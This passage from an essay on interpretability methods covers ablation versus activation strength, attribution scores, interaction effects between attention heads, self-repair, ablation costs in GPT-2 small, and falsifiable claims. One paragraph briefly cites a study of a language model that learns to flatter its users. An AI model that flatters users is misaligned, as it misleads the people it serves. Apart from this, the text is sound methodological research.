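By strength the components rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and by single effect they rank 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The differences are −3, 0, 0, −1 and 4, and their squares add up to 26. The rank correlation for n components is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3

With five components, about a third of all possible orderings would give a correlation of −0.3 or lower, so five are too few to conclude that strength is a misleading guide to causal importance in general. The same correlation across 144 heads would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

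Selecting components by activation strength would keep A and B but miss E, which has the largest effect. E might sit in an early layer where all activations are small, and comparing components within layers would test that. A and E support the view that activity doesn't reveal contribution, but B is both strong and important, and that view can't be used to predict what happens to D.

The attribution scores rank all five components correctly, which supports combining activation with sensitivity. D's score is also correct for the intact network, where removing D has no effect, but it would have to be recalculated with B removed to help predict the damaged network's behavior. D fits the view that a component's importance depends on the other components. Removing B and D together has an effect of 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, more than twice the 0.8 sum of their separate effects.

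The reason D matters more without B would still be unclear. Suppose the output is 3.0 in the intact network, 2.2 without B, and 1.3 without B and D. A researcher could remove B and hold D at its intact-network output. If the result is 1.3, D had compensated by changing its output. If it is 2.2, D hadn't changed, and later layers depended more on the same signal. Removing A instead of B would show whether D responds to any damage or only to the loss of B.

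*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* measured how far later layers combine two signals in a way that simple addition can't explain. It changed an early head in the indirect-object circuit and a name mover, separately and together, and calculated

interaction = Y(both changed) − Y(early head changed) − Y(name mover changed) + Y(neither changed)

The name mover's output stayed fixed unless it was the head being changed, so it couldn't respond to changes in the early head. The interaction between the two heads was 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect in a typical run, and 17% at most. For this pair of heads, an effect measured in the intact network stayed about the same when the other head was also changed. This result is compatible with strong self-repair, which happens when heads can respond to changes in other heads.

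### What the measurements cost

Measuring every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 ablations, one per head. Huang's whole analysis ran in 199 seconds on a laptop without a graphics processor, or about 1.4 seconds per head. The table estimates how long larger combinations would take at that rate.

| Heads removed at once | Number of combinations | Time at 1.4 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 144 | 3 minutes |
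| Two | 10,296 | 4 hours |
| Three | 487,344 | 8 days |
| Any number | about 2 × 10⁴³ | about 10³⁶ years |

The proposed experiment needs 288 ablations of the intact network and 282 more after the leading heads are removed, which together would take about 13 minutes. Repeating the second round with 20 matched control sets, using only one kind of ablation, would add just over an hour. These runs are short enough that there is little reason to estimate the effects instead of measuring them directly.

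In a model with millions of neurons, researchers can reasonably use attribution scores instead of ablating every neuron if exact ablations on the same task confirm the scores for a random sample of neurons, not just for the highest-scoring ones. To find backup neurons, which compensate when others are removed, researchers would have to recalculate the scores after each removal.

Testing pairs is practical if researchers first narrow the list of candidates. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten heads with known roles in the indirect-object task, which form only 45 pairs, and found the strongest cooperation between an induction head and one that suppresses the repeated name. Choosing heads by their known roles will miss any partner whose involvement nobody suspected.

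Sampling is another option. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) removes random subsets of components and fits a regression to predict the output from which components are missing. This works well for average effects but poorly for rare combinations. If each run removes a random 10% of heads, all three name movers will be missing in about one run in 1,000, and all three plus a particular backup in about one in 10,000.

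### What each result would justify

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, explain how to make a vague idea about neurons falsifiable. The claim that selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network can't be tested, because nobody has said what would count as a foundation. An experiment could disprove the claim that such neurons exist, but confirming it would reveal little about whether the network uses them. Their strongest version of the hypothesis predicts that removing a neuron selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis that the network relies on combinations of neurons, in which case removing a direction that spans several neurons should reduce accuracy more.

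The equivalent claim here would be that, among heads in the same layer, those with stronger activations have larger effects, even after allowing for the size of the change. The claim is wrong if attribution scores predict the effects and adding activation strength doesn't improve the prediction.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that strong or selective activity shows at most that information is present in a component. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of how a language model comes to flatter its users, found two heads that seemed selective for particular kinds of flattery, but removing them had almost no effect. It found a different, important head only through ablation.

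An effect larger than that of every control shows that the output depends on the component, but not what the component does. Hu and colleagues describe an example in zebra finches, where silencing one brain area disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden silencing had disturbed other areas that depend on it, so the immediate effect didn't show what the silenced area does. To establish a component's role, researchers have to predict something more specific. For instance, if a head copies names, changing the name in the prompt should change which token the head promotes.

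Removing one component may have almost no effect because another can do the same job. If the effect grows once another component has been removed, the two interact, and comparing the effect of removing both with the sum of their separate effects helps show how. A joint effect larger than the sum suggests that one can stand in for the other. A smaller one may mean that both belong to the same chain, so that removing either one causes most of the damage. *Gotta Catch them all* found that removing six heads together did only about a fifth of the damage their separate effects add up to, and attributed this to the heads compensating for each other. A chain seems a more natural explanation, since heads that have all been removed can't compensate for anything.

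All these conclusions hold for a particular set of interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats every reported effect as an average over a population of tests, and researchers should state what that population is. *Position* (2026) recommends that they also state their assumptions, such as that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway or that the output measure captures the behaviour they care about.

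Comparing networks by layer is more informative than comparing them by head number, because heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training. Ye reports that head 3 in the last layer was more important than its gradient suggested in seven of ten sorting networks, but head 3 in one network doesn't correspond to head 3 in another. Across the ten networks, gradients overestimated the importance of 21 heads in the second layer and none in the last, where they underestimated 17.
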